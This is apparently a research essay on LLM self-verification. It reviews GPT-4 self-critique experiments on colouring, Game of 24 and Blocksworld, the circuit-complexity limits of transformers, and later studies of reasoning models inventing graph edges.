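| Task | One attempt | Loop, GPT-4 checks | Loop, program gives only the verdict | Loop, program names the first error | 15 separate attempts, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

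GPT-4 solved far fewer colouring problems when it checked its own answers than when there was no checking. In the 2023 experiment, too, it solved 16 problems in one attempt but only 1 in the self-checking loop. Stechly and colleagues examined the loop's 100 runs. GPT-4 wrote a correct colouring at some point in 40 of them but never recognized one as correct. In 39 of those runs, it claimed that the correct colouring had bad edges and moved on to another. In the other run, the correct colouring came after the last round of feedback and so became the final answer. GPT-4 ended only four runs by accepting a colouring, and all four colourings were wrong.

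A false rejection wasted a round and could easily spoil a correct colouring, because GPT-4 acted on whatever criticism it received, even when the edge it was told to fix was already fine. In another experiment, the researchers picked an edge whose ends had different colours and told GPT-4 that they had the same colour. In the next colouring, those ends had different colours 94% of the time, the same figure as when the criticism was true.

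When a program checked the answers, the loop solved nearly 40% of the colouring problems. It made no difference whether the program listed every bad edge, named one, or only reported that the colouring was wrong. Fifteen separate attempts did just as well, and 25 attempts reached 44%. The improvement came from many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one.

Stechly and colleagues drew the same conclusion for all their tasks, but it does not fit Blocksworld. The loop solved 60% of the Blocksworld problems when GPT-4 was told only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when it was told which action failed and why. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati found a smaller difference in the same direction on 50 problems, 74% against 86%. So accurate criticism of a plan probably helped GPT-4, although it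 could seldom produce such criticism itself.

Blocksworld is also the only task on which GPT-4's own checking raised the score, from 40% to 55%. More attempts alone would not have produced this gain, because they still require a way to choose among them, and taking the most common of 15 answers gave only 42%. GPT-4's verdicts on ordinary Blocksworld plans were good enough to help, though they helped much less than a program's.

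### Approximate retrieval and its rivals

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati argued that GPT-4 failed because a language model mostly reproduces text like its training data, which they called approximate retrieval. If they are right, a short check is no easier for the model than a long search unless similar checks were common in training.

Mystery Blocksworld is the best evidence for this view. Stories and puzzles about stacking blocks are common, and GPT-4's verdicts became useless when that language was replaced with unusual statements about objects that "crave" provinces. The colouring results also fit, since few people write out lists of edges and check them one by one.

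The Game of 24 fits less well. GPT-4 solved only 5% of the puzzles in one attempt, but it accepted 79% of the correct expressions and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, as the argument from complexity theory predicts. Approximate retrieval may also explain this result, since worked arithmetic is so common in the training data, but it can explain almost any result unless one says in advance which tasks are familiar enough. There is much better support for the narrower claim that the number of steps in a check does not predict how well GPT-4 performs it. GPT-4 could not check a colouring, which takes about 24 comparisons, and it could check plans in only one of Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, although both need exactly the same steps.

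GPT-4 had no general tendency to reject answers. It accepted only 6% of the colourings and 1% of the plans in Mystery Blocksworld, but it accepted 39% of the plans in ordinary Blocksworld, where 31% were correct.

The figures from Valmeekam and colleagues' Blocksworld loop misleadingly suggest the opposite tendency, because they cover only the final plan of each run, and a run normally ends when GPT-4 accepts a plan. GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 correct final plans and 38 of the 45 wrong ones. The runs lasted 3.48 rounds on average, so GPT-4 judged about 350 plans and rejected some 250 of them. If nearly all of the rejected plans were wrong, GPT-4 accepted about one wrong plan in eight. That is close to the 18.6% in the later experiment and far below the 84% that Valmeekam and colleagues give.

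GPT-4 may still have had a bias towards answering "no" that was limited to colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. It might have partly distinguished better candidates from worse ones but required far too much evidence before accepting one. Yes-or-no verdicts cannot rule this out when nearly all of them are "no". Ruling it out would require the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the two answers, which the experiments did not record.

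The need to check the number of colours as well as the edges probably explains little of GPT-4's failure on the colouring task, although a two-part instruction is easier to misread. Proving that a graph needs four colours can be hard, but the prompt gave the smallest number, so GPT-4 only had to count the colours in the candidate. If the extra condition had confused it, it would have objected to the number of colours in correct colourings, but it mostly cited edges that did not exist.

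A more serious rival explanation is that GPT-4 had little room to work through the problem before answering. The colouring prompt required either the success phrase alone or a list of faults, so GPT-4 had to commit to a verdict in its first few words, before writing down any comparisons. Once it began to report a fault, it had to name a pair of vertices. Among the sample replies the researchers print, the only one that accepts a colouring ignores the instruction and first goes through the graph vertex by vertex.

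Stechly and colleagues tested this by repeating the checks with a prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

| Task | Correct rejected: verdict only | Correct rejected: reasoning first | Wrong accepted: verdict only | Wrong accepted: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 60.2% | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 4.3% | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 23.9% | 18.6% | 7.6% |
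| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 72.8% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 became a nearly perfect verifier but produced 17 times as much output. On colouring, it now accepted 40% of the correct candidates and 11% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts carried information. Its accuracy rose to 77.6%, just above the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every candidate. The new colouring prompt also defined a correct colouring more clearly and required a list of bad edges, so the extra reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

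These gains suggest that GPT-4 had some ability to check colourings, and some of the original failure was due to the format. But most of the failure remained. GPT-4 still rejected three in five correct colourings, even though it had the chance to go through the edges one at a time.

In the loop, written reasoning raised the Game of 24 score from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with a program, but the colouring score fell from 2% to 0%. The colouring result is hard to reconcile with the improved verdicts, because about 16 of GPT-4's first colourings should have been correct, and if it had accepted 40% of them, the loop would have solved at least six problems. GPT-4 may have judged its own colourings less accurately than the prepared ones, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

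### Later models

Disguising the words still lowers performance in newer models, but by less. Most of the evidence is about finding plans rather than checking them. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the same 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40% with every name replaced. Because the problems stayed the same, this test isolates the effect of vocabulary better than the comparison with Mystery Blocksworld did, though 40 problems is a small sample.

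In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, many of them far larger than the tasks given to GPT-4, before and after replacing the names with random strings. The replacement reduced the number of tasks solved from 20 to 0 for GPT-4.1, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best conventional planner, which is unaffected by names, solved 234.

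Gemini's written reasoning also helps test whether approximate retrieval explains its results. In four of the domains, including Blocksworld, the model often recognized the familiar puzzle from its structure despite the random names, and may then have relied on what it had learned about that puzzle. In the other four, it never identified the puzzle but solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names, which retrieval in the ordinary sense cannot account for.

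None of these studies repeated the test on the 500 colourings. In competition mathematics, models from 2026 still often fail to recognize their own correct answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini produced a correct answer in at least one of eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but picked a correct one on only 41.9%. The model still gained from judging its own work, unlike GPT-4 with its colourings.

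The closest thing to a replication is *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar loop with models from October 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% in one attempt and 89.3% when it checked its own plans, taking a majority vote over five checks. With a program as the verifier, it solved 91.5%. In Mystery Blocksworld, self-checking raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the 37.3% with a program. The disguised words still made plans much harder to find, but using the model's own checks instead of a program no longer measurably lowered the score.

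GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on Blocksworld, by about 21 percentage points each, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not. False rejections, which had ruined GPT-4's colouring loop, were now very rare, and most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model accepted.

Newer models are only part of the reason; the prompt also mattered. In this study it contained the formal rules of the task and a three-step procedure for checking each action: look up its conditions, verify that they hold, then apply the action and write out the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues tested the effect of removing these instructions on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. With the full prompt and no majority vote, self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 55.7% to 79.5%. Without the formal rules it reached 74.4%, and without the three-step procedure as well, 64.0%. With only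 a general instruction to use chain-of-thought reasoning, and none to verify each action, the score rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. The model also accepted plans much sooner, so the loop used little more than half as many calls.

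## What a transformer can compute in one pass and with written reasoning

GPT-4 might have failed to check colourings because no network of its kind could do so, however it was trained. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. The designers fix the number of layers before training, so a forward pass uses as many layers for a graph with ten vertices as for one with ten thousand, whereas the for-loop runs longer on a larger graph.

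This suggests a first meaning for "easy to check", which is that a transformer can express the check. It can do so if some setting of its weights would give the right verdict on every input, even if training never finds those weights.

### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

Theorists study what transformers can express by comparing them with circuits, because both do many operations in parallel but few steps in sequence. A circuit consists of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips a single bit. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output.

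A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a whole problem takes a family of circuits, one for every input length n. In three important classes of such families, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with n:

- AC0 circuits have a depth that does not grow with n. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs.
- TC0 circuits are the same, except that they can also use MAJORITY gates.
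- NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

Each class contains the one before it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit family can compute the majority of n bits. Nobody has proved that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, though *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this as widely believed. In August 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Threshold circuits define TC0, and according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers lack strong lower bounds even for those of depth three. Placing any of the problems below outside TC0 therefore relies on an unproved assumption.

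### The colouring and SAT checks as circuits

To turn the colouring check into a circuit, give each pair of vertices an input bit that is 1 if an edge joins them. Give each vertex one bit per colour, which is 1 if the candidate assigns it that colour. The five-vertex graph used earlier has 10 pairs of vertices, so with three colours it needs 10 + 15 = 25 input bits. The circuit has three layers:

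1. NOT gates flip every input bit.
2. For each pair of vertices u and v and each colour c, an OR gate outputs 1 if no edge joins u and v, or u does not have colour c, or v does not have colour c. This takes 30 gates. Another 20 OR gates check that each vertex has at least one colour and that none has two.
3. A single AND gate accepts if all 50 OR gates output 1.

In the wrong candidate, D and E are both green. The OR gate for D, E and green receives three 0s, so it outputs 0 and the AND gate rejects. The for-loop took 15 steps to find this edge, but the circuit examines all the edges at once. A graph with 17 vertices, the largest size in the GPT-4 experiments, needs 476 OR gates for three colours but still only three layers.

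The SAT circuit needs one more layer because the formula is part of the input. For each clause and each variable, one bit records whether the clause contains the variable, and another records whether it contains the variable's negation. One more bit per variable gives its value, true or false, in the candidate assignment.

1. NOT gates flip the candidate's values.
2. For each clause and variable, one AND gate tests whether the variable appears in the clause and is true. Another tests whether its negation appears and the variable is false.
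3. An OR gate for each clause outputs 1 if any of the clause's alternatives holds.
4. An AND gate accepts if every clause holds.

Cook's formula, with four clauses and four variables, needs 32 AND gates in the second layer. The wrong candidate makes Q true and the other three variables false. All eight AND gates for the clause "P or not-Q or S" then output 0, so the clause's OR gate outputs 0 and the last gate rejects the candidate.

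Neither circuit counts anything or uses a MAJORITY gate, so both checks are in AC0. A prompt presents the graph as text instead of a table of bits, but this adds only a few layers, because a circuit can compare every name in the edge list with every name in the colouring in parallel.

### Certificates that make any NP check shallow

Every problem in NP has a check as shallow as these if one can choose the form of the certificate. This follows from a theorem that Ronald Fagin published in 1974. He proved that a property of finite structures, such as graphs, is in NP exactly when a sentence of the form "there are tables R₁, …, Rₖ such that φ" defines it. Here φ is a fixed statement that uses only "and", "or", "not", "for every element" and "for some element". For 3-colouring, the tables list the red, green and blue vertices, and φ is the condition that every vertex is on exactly one list and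 no edge joins two vertices on the same list.

The tables are a certificate, and a constant-depth circuit can check φ. Each "for every vertex" becomes an AND gate with one input per vertex, and each "for some vertex" becomes an OR gate. The number of layers depends only on φ, which is the same for all graphs. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, AC0 can compute exactly the properties that this kind of logic can express when it can also refer to the binary digits of numbers.

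Fagin's theorem holds because a certificate can include the verifier's working. If a verifier takes n² steps, the certificate can include a table in which each row records the contents of the verifier's memory after one step. Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above, so a circuit can check all of them at once. But this makes the certificate much longer, with about n⁴ entries.

For example, the number 7 is a certificate that 91 is composite, but checking it requires a division, and AC0 circuits cannot multiply or divide long numbers. A longer certificate could also give the other factor, 13, and the working for 7 × 13: 7 × 3 = 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2; then 7 × 1 + 2 = 9. Because the carries are written down, each column is a small check that can be done at the same time as the others. For longer numbers, the certificate would also need the running totals.

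The depth needed to check a certificate therefore depends on its form as well as on the problem. A long certificate that includes the intermediate steps can be easier for a shallow network to check than a short one that omits them.

### What one forward pass can do

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the length of these vectors is the network's width. Each layer has two steps. In the first, called attention, each position i takes a weighted average of information from position i and the positions before it. Position j has a weight proportional to

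exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors of length d that the network computes at the two positions. The better they match, the more position j contributes. In the second step, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately.

A constant-depth circuit can imitate each of these operations. Since the number of layers is fixed, stacking the circuits for all the layers keeps the depth constant. The gates required depend on the precision of the network's numbers. If each number has a fixed number of bits, AC0 circuits are enough. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, taking averages requires MAJORITY gates, and the network stays within TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists often choose the second assumption because a network with a fixed number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over longer and longer texts.

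Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that the earlier proofs assumed a computer adds all the numbers exactly and then rounds the total. Real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. They proved that both limits still hold with this kind of rounding, though for logarithmic precision they had to assume fixed-point numbers. They left the floating-point case open.

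They also proved a converse: if the width can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can compute everything in AC0 with fixed precision and everything in TC0 with logarithmic precision. Such transformers can therefore do both the colouring check and the SAT check in one forward pass. However, the proof allows a different network for every input length, whereas a real language model uses the same weights and width for all of them.

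For graphs as small as those given to GPT-4, a suitable network can be described directly. Suppose the prompt lists the edges and then the colours, one vertex per line, and one of these lines is "Vertex 7: red". At the end of that line, one attention step averages over all the edges that involve vertex 7, which marks its neighbours in a vector with one slot per vertex. Another attention step in the same layer averages over the colour lines so far that contain "red", which marks the red vertices in a second vector. Later layers test whether any vertex other than 7 has both marks, which would mean it shares an edge and a colour with vertex 7. The position that produces the verdict then uses attention to detect whether any line contained such a clash.

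For 17 vertices, this takes a few layers and vectors of a few hundred numbers at most. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's dimensions, but its predecessor GPT-3 had 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. It is therefore very unlikely that GPT-4 failed on colourings because it had too few layers or its vectors were too short.

### What written reasoning adds

Some calculations seem to need more depth than one pass provides. In arithmetic with nested brackets, the value of an outer bracket depends on the brackets inside it. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied such expressions modulo a prime number, which avoids rounding problems. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomial width can evaluate every expression directly. But a transformer with five layers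 and fixed width can evaluate them all by writing out the expression repeatedly and doing one operation each time.

Li and colleagues proved more generally that with T tokens of written reasoning, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Their construction writes one token for each gate. For each position, the transformer stores the type of the next gate and where its inputs come from. Attention retrieves the two input values from the text so far, the small network in the layer computes the gate's output, and the software adds this value to the text for later passes to use. A chain of 1,000 gates needs 1,000 forward passes, each of which can be shallow.

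The written reasoning has to record the intermediate values of the computation. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning did no better than when it answered immediately.

A very short text does not help either. If a network writes log₂ n tokens, each of them 0 or 1, there are only n possible texts. A circuit can try all n in parallel and keep the one the network would have written, so the whole computation still has constant depth. If the length of the text can be any polynomial in n, transformers with logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in P. This theorem, which Kolaitis and Sengupta include in their survey, applies to a single network for all input lengths. It assumes an idealized form of attention that takes a plain average over only the best-matching positions.

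Since an NP verifier runs in polynomial time, a transformer with enough written reasoning can express the check for any problem in NP, even if the certificate includes none of the intermediate steps.

Training experiments suggest that these limits matter in practice for tasks with a long chain of dependent steps. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written reasoning, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing, but with it the networks solved the task. Merrill and Sabharwal (*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 2025) trained networks with 6 to 24 layers, without written reasoning, on a similar task. Handling a series twice as long took about 4.8 more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more items.

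### A path as a certificate

Connectivity is a clear case in which a certificate reduces the depth required. The problem is to decide whether a graph has a path from point s to point t. One method finds all pairs of points joined by a short path, then repeatedly doubles the maximum path length. Let Bₗ(i, j) be true if some path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from i to j. Then Bₗ₊₁(i, j) is true exactly when Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are both true for some point k. Each doubling takes two layers of gates, and a graph with n points needs about log₂ n doublings, so the depth grows with the graph. Most theorists believe that no constant-depth method exists, even with MAJORITY gates.

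Checking a path is much simpler. In the five-vertex graph, the path B, C, D, E is a certificate that B and E are connected. A circuit looks up the edges B–C, C–D and D–E at the same time, and an AND gate combines the results. The candidate B, D, E fails because the graph has no edge between B and D. Checking a path through a thousand vertices takes more gates but no more layers.

If s and t are not connected, there is no path to show, as *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) points out. The certificate can instead mark every point reachable from s. A verifier then confirms that s is marked, that t is not, and that no edge leads from a marked point to an unmarked one. This check has the same form as the colouring check, so it is also in AC0. Both answers to a connectivity question therefore have certificates that a shallow circuit can check, although finding the answer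 probably requires more depth.

To avoid the asymmetry of paths, Mirtaheri and colleagues studied a version in which s is connected to exactly one of two points and the model must determine which. Assuming, as they do, that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in logarithmic memory, transformers that write only a constant number of tokens do no better than guessing on large graphs in the worst case. This holds even after a majority vote over polynomially many attempts, because a shallow circuit can compute the vote, so voting adds no useful depth. A single piece of written reasoning of polynomial length is enough, because the network can explore the graph step by step.

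These results are about graphs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal used the doubling method to construct a transformer that solves connectivity on a graph of n points with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, as in some small language models, it handles up to 128 points, and with 80 layers about 2.1 billion. The construction is far from practical because it adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, over two million for 128 points. It also uses attention to later positions in the text, which GPT-style models lack. But it proves that a fixed number of layers does not rule out solving connectivity on a small graph.

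### From shallow checks to good judges

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, applied the connectivity argument to reasoning in general. They are a different group from the one that studied nested arithmetic. In their training method, several models answer a question in turn, each with access to the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as a reference for training the others. In an appendix, they argue why the models might judge answers better than they produce them.

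In this argument, reasoning is a path through a graph from the premises to the conclusion. Each point is a statement, and each edge is a valid inference. Checking a proposed path is in TC0, because a circuit can look up every inference at once and combine the results with an AND gate. Finding a path is a connectivity problem. If some conclusions require several premises together, finding a derivation is at least as hard as any problem in P. Feng and colleagues conclude that judging a response is "well within the capabilities of low-depth transformers".

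One of their claims about finding paths is too strong. They say ordinary path-finding is outside TC1 unless an unlikely equality between classes holds. TC1 is a larger class than TC0, and its circuits with MAJORITY gates can have logarithmic depth. But the doubling method needs only logarithmic depth, and Merrill and Sabharwal cite connectivity as a problem in TC1. It is enough for the argument that path-finding is outside TC0 under a standard assumption, which is a weaker claim.

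A more serious problem is that the graph has to list every valid inference, either in the prompt or in the network's weights. Looking up an inference is easy, but nobody has such a list for a mathematics problem in ordinary language, and the main difficulty in checking a solution is often deciding whether one line follows from another. Modeling reasoning as a graph leaves out this difficulty, so it suits formal proofs, where a short program can check each step, much better than essays or proofs in prose.

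Even where such a list exists, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and the paper's experiments do not test whether the trained models have them. The experiments added up the log-probabilities that a model gave to each response's tokens and picked the response with the highest total. This total measures how probable the text is under the model, and computing it does not require the model to check any individual step.

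### Depth and GPT-4's errors

If circuit depth determined how hard a check is for a language model, GPT-4's errors should increase with the depth of the checks in its four tasks. Checking a colouring is in AC0. Evaluating nested arithmetic, the general form of the Game of 24 check, is not even in TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1.

A shallow circuit can verify a Blocksworld plan, even though each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. Suppose the twelfth action requires block C to have nothing on top of it. This condition holds if C was clear at the start or an earlier action cleared it, and no action between then and the twelfth put a block on C or picked it up. The circuit can test all the earlier actions for this at once, and do the same for every condition in the plan.

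The method works for any task in STRIPS, a standard planning formalism in which an action always has the same effects. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that the valid plans for a fixed STRIPS problem form a "star-free" language, and all such languages are in AC0. Plans can be harder to check if an action's effects depend on the situation. In the game Lights Out, for example, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, so each light's final state depends on whether it was toggled an odd or even number of times. AC0 circuits cannot determine this for long plans.

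Checking a colouring or a plan in either version of Blocksworld is therefore in AC0, and only the Game of 24 check belongs to a family that probably needs more depth. The GPT-4 errors that Stechly and colleagues recorded do not increase with the depth of the check. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct colourings and correct plans for disguised Blocksworld, but only about a fifth of the correct Game of 24 expressions. It also did far better on ordinary Blocksworld than on the disguised version, although the two checks have the same depth.

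This comparison is an inference from separate theorems and experiments, and it has two main weaknesses. The first is that classes like AC0 and NC1 describe how circuit depth grows with input size, whereas GPT-4 was tested only on small problems. A Game of 24 expression has four numbers and three operations, so its brackets cannot be deeply nested. A finite table could give the verdict for inputs of any fixed size, so the difference between the classes disappears. The low error rate on the Game of 24 therefore does not show that GPT-4 could handle deep arithmetic in one pass.

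The second weakness is that GPT-4 may be biased towards rejecting colourings and disguised plans. If so, its false rejections would be a poor measure of how well it did the underlying comparisons.

Depth remains a poor explanation for the failures despite these two weaknesses. Small graphs make the colouring check even easier to express, and a bias towards rejecting would be a fault of GPT-4's particular weights, since other weights could avoid it. GPT-4 also still rejected most correct colourings when it wrote out its reasoning first, even though written reasoning in principle lets a transformer carry out any polynomial-time check.

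Sarrof and colleagues provide more direct evidence that trained transformers can get a check wrong even when it is expressible. They trained transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to check plans for putting coloured balls into bags. In one version, a plan could add a colour only if the bag lacked it and remove a colour only if the bag contained it. A network could therefore tell whether a colour was in a bag at the end by counting its additions and removals. The other version allowed redundant actions, so the network had to find the last action that affected that colour. AC0 circuits can check both versions. The researchers trained the networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the first version but fell as the plans got longer in the second.

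Training can teach a network to carry out a check reliably only if the network can express that check. Transformers can easily express the checks for colourings and Blocksworld plans, so limits on what they can express cannot explain why GPT-4 failed at checking one and largely succeeded at checking the other.

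## How small errors add up over many constraints

A network that can express a check may still get individual comparisons wrong. "Easy to check" can therefore also mean that the network stays reliable however many times it has to repeat the comparison. A graph colouring is correct only if every edge joins two vertices of different colours, so one verdict depends on dozens of comparisons, and a verifier that is right about nearly every edge can still reject most correct colourings.

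### False alarms and missed conflicts

A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a verifier looks at every constraint once, and at each constraint that the candidate satisfies it wrongly reports a conflict with probability a. If these false alarms are independent of one another, the verifier accepts a correct candidate with m constraints with probability

(1 − a)ᵐ.

The graphs given to GPT-4 had 24 edges on average. A larger case is a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 213 clauses, because random formulas tend to be hardest to solve at about 4.26 clauses per variable. The table shows how often the verifier accepts a correct candidate.

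| False alarms per constraint | 24 edges | 213 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 79% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 81% |

A verifier that correctly judges 99 of every 100 satisfied constraints rejects a fifth of the correct colourings and almost nine in ten of the correct assignments. To accept 95% of correct candidates, it can wrongly flag at most one edge in about 470 for the graphs and one clause in about 4,150 for the formula.

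Missed conflicts follow a different rule. Let b be the probability that the verifier overlooks a constraint that the candidate violates. If a wrong candidate violates v of the m constraints, the verifier accepts it with probability

bᵛ(1 − a)ᵐ⁻ᵛ.

Without false alarms, the probability of acceptance is bᵛ, so the number of satisfied constraints has no effect. If b is 10%, the verifier accepts one in ten colourings with a single bad edge and one in a thousand with three, whether the graph has 24 edges or 24,000.

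The risk from missed conflicts depends on where the wrong candidates come from. A random colouring with three colours violates a third of the edges on average, or 8 out of 24, and a random assignment violates about 27 of the 213 clauses. Even a verifier that overlooks half of all conflicts will reject nearly all such candidates. It is much more likely to accept a candidate with only one flaw, which is what an adversary would send or a good solver would produce when it narrowly fails. False alarms can hide this weakness, because a verifier that raises enough of them rejects flawed and correct candidates alike.

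### Fitting the model to GPT-4

GPT-4 accepted only 4% of the correct colourings. A false-alarm rate of 12% per edge would produce that figure, so GPT-4 could have judged about 88% of the edges correctly and still have seemed a very poor verifier.

But the model also predicts that GPT-4 should have accepted fewer of the wrong colourings, since these could be rejected for a real conflict as well as a false alarm. GPT-4 accepted between 6% and 7% of them. The model only gives that figure if b is close to 100%, meaning that GPT-4 missed almost every real conflict. The verdicts of such a verifier have almost nothing to do with whether the colouring is correct, so its errors are more than occasional slips in checking edges.

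The error model fits GPT-4's results better when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before answering. It then accepted 40% of the correct colourings and 11% of the wrong ones. The 40% acceptance rate corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 4% per edge. Writing out the reasoning cut the false-alarm rate to a third, which raised acceptance of correct colourings tenfold.

The number of edges may also be the wrong value for m. GPT-4's false alarms were mostly invented edges between vertices of the same colour, so it could make this mistake on any such pair. Dividing 14 vertices as evenly as possible gives 26 same-coloured pairs with three colours and 18 with four. The estimate of a therefore changes little for GPT-4's graphs, but the difference matters for larger ones. A planar graph with 100 vertices has at most 294 edges, while an even colouring with four colours has 1,200 same-coloured pairs.

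### Edges that reasoning models invent

Newer models, trained to write long reasoning before they answer, also refer to edges that are not in the graph. This evidence comes from tasks where the model has to find a colouring, so it bears only indirectly on checking one.

In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) asked six models to colour small graphs with a fixed number of colours or to answer that this was impossible. On graphs with eight vertices and four colours, the four non-reasoning models failed on more than 60% of the harder colourable problems. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had failure rates below 20% on every type of problem.

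The reasoning models did worst on graphs that are hard to colour one vertex at a time without changing earlier choices. When the problem was worded as graph colouring, o1-mini's error rate rose from about 4.5% on moderately difficult graphs to 16% on these, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 3% to 10.5%. Heyman and Zylberberg took this as a sign that the models were weak at searching through possibilities.

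Their follow-up, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, undercut that explanation. Graphs that are hard to colour this way tend to have more edges. When the researchers compared graphs with the same number of edges, both models made fewer errors on the ones that needed more search. When the amount of search was roughly constant, the models made more errors on graphs with 20 edges than on graphs with 19, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

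The main experiment in the follow-up used 500 graphs with eight vertices and 14 to 23 edges. Four colours were enough for 306 of them. Each model received every problem five times in each of two wordings. One described a graph, and the other a party where no two friends want to wear the same colour shirt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the colourable problems in the graph wording and more than 20% in the party wording. At the highest reasoning settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, neither model made an error in 2,500 replies to the graph wording. In the party wording, o3-mini made two errors and Grok 3 Mini Beta made five. Both made far more errors at lower settings.

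Nearly all the models erred mostly by declaring a colourable graph impossible to colour. In many of these replies, the written reasoning relied on an edge that the prompt did not list. If the invented edges had existed, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong claims of impossibility in the graph wording would have been right, as would 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 in the party wording. For Grok 3 Mini at its low setting, the figure was only 17 of 143, so that model must often have failed for other reasons.

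Models invented some edges more often than others. When the vertices were numbered 0 to 7, models generally invented 6–7 most often, followed by 5–6 and, to a lesser extent, 5–7. When the problem was worded as a party, with guests named alphabetically from Alice to Heather, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather. The researchers generated the graphs at random without favouring any vertex, so the edges that were actually missing showed no such pattern.

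Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers also tested the effect using only final answers. They made 400 colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges, and another 400 of the same kind in which the edge 6–7 was missing and adding it would make the graph impossible to colour. A model that invented this edge but otherwise reasoned correctly would give the wrong answer on every graph in the second set. For almost every model and wording, errors increased from the original colourable graphs to the first new set, and again to the second.

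This is good evidence that invented edges cause wrong answers. A third set, built around a pair such as 0–1, would have strengthened it by separating the effect of this particular pair from any general difficulty of graphs in which two vertices must share a colour. The graphs in the first new set provide a partial control, since each also lacks at least one edge that would make the graph impossible to colour.

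More reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. On graphs with 12 vertices, six colours and 47 to 56 edges, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at their highest settings were wrong at most a few percent of the time, though still much more often than on graphs with eight vertices. They most often invented the edge 10–11, which again joins the last two vertices. The researchers suggest that models may confuse facts from the prompt with statements in their own unfinished reasoning, or may represent higher-numbered items less distinctly. They did not test either explanation.

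Inventing an edge while solving rules out colourings that are in fact allowed, whereas inventing it while checking would cause a correct colouring to be rejected only if both vertices have the same colour. For example, an eight-vertex graph with 19 edges has nine pairs of vertices with no edge between them. Suppose 6–7 is one of those pairs. A correct colouring that uses each of four colours twice gives the same colour to both vertices in four of the nine pairs, so a verifier that always invented the edge 6–7 would reject roughly four in nine such colourings.

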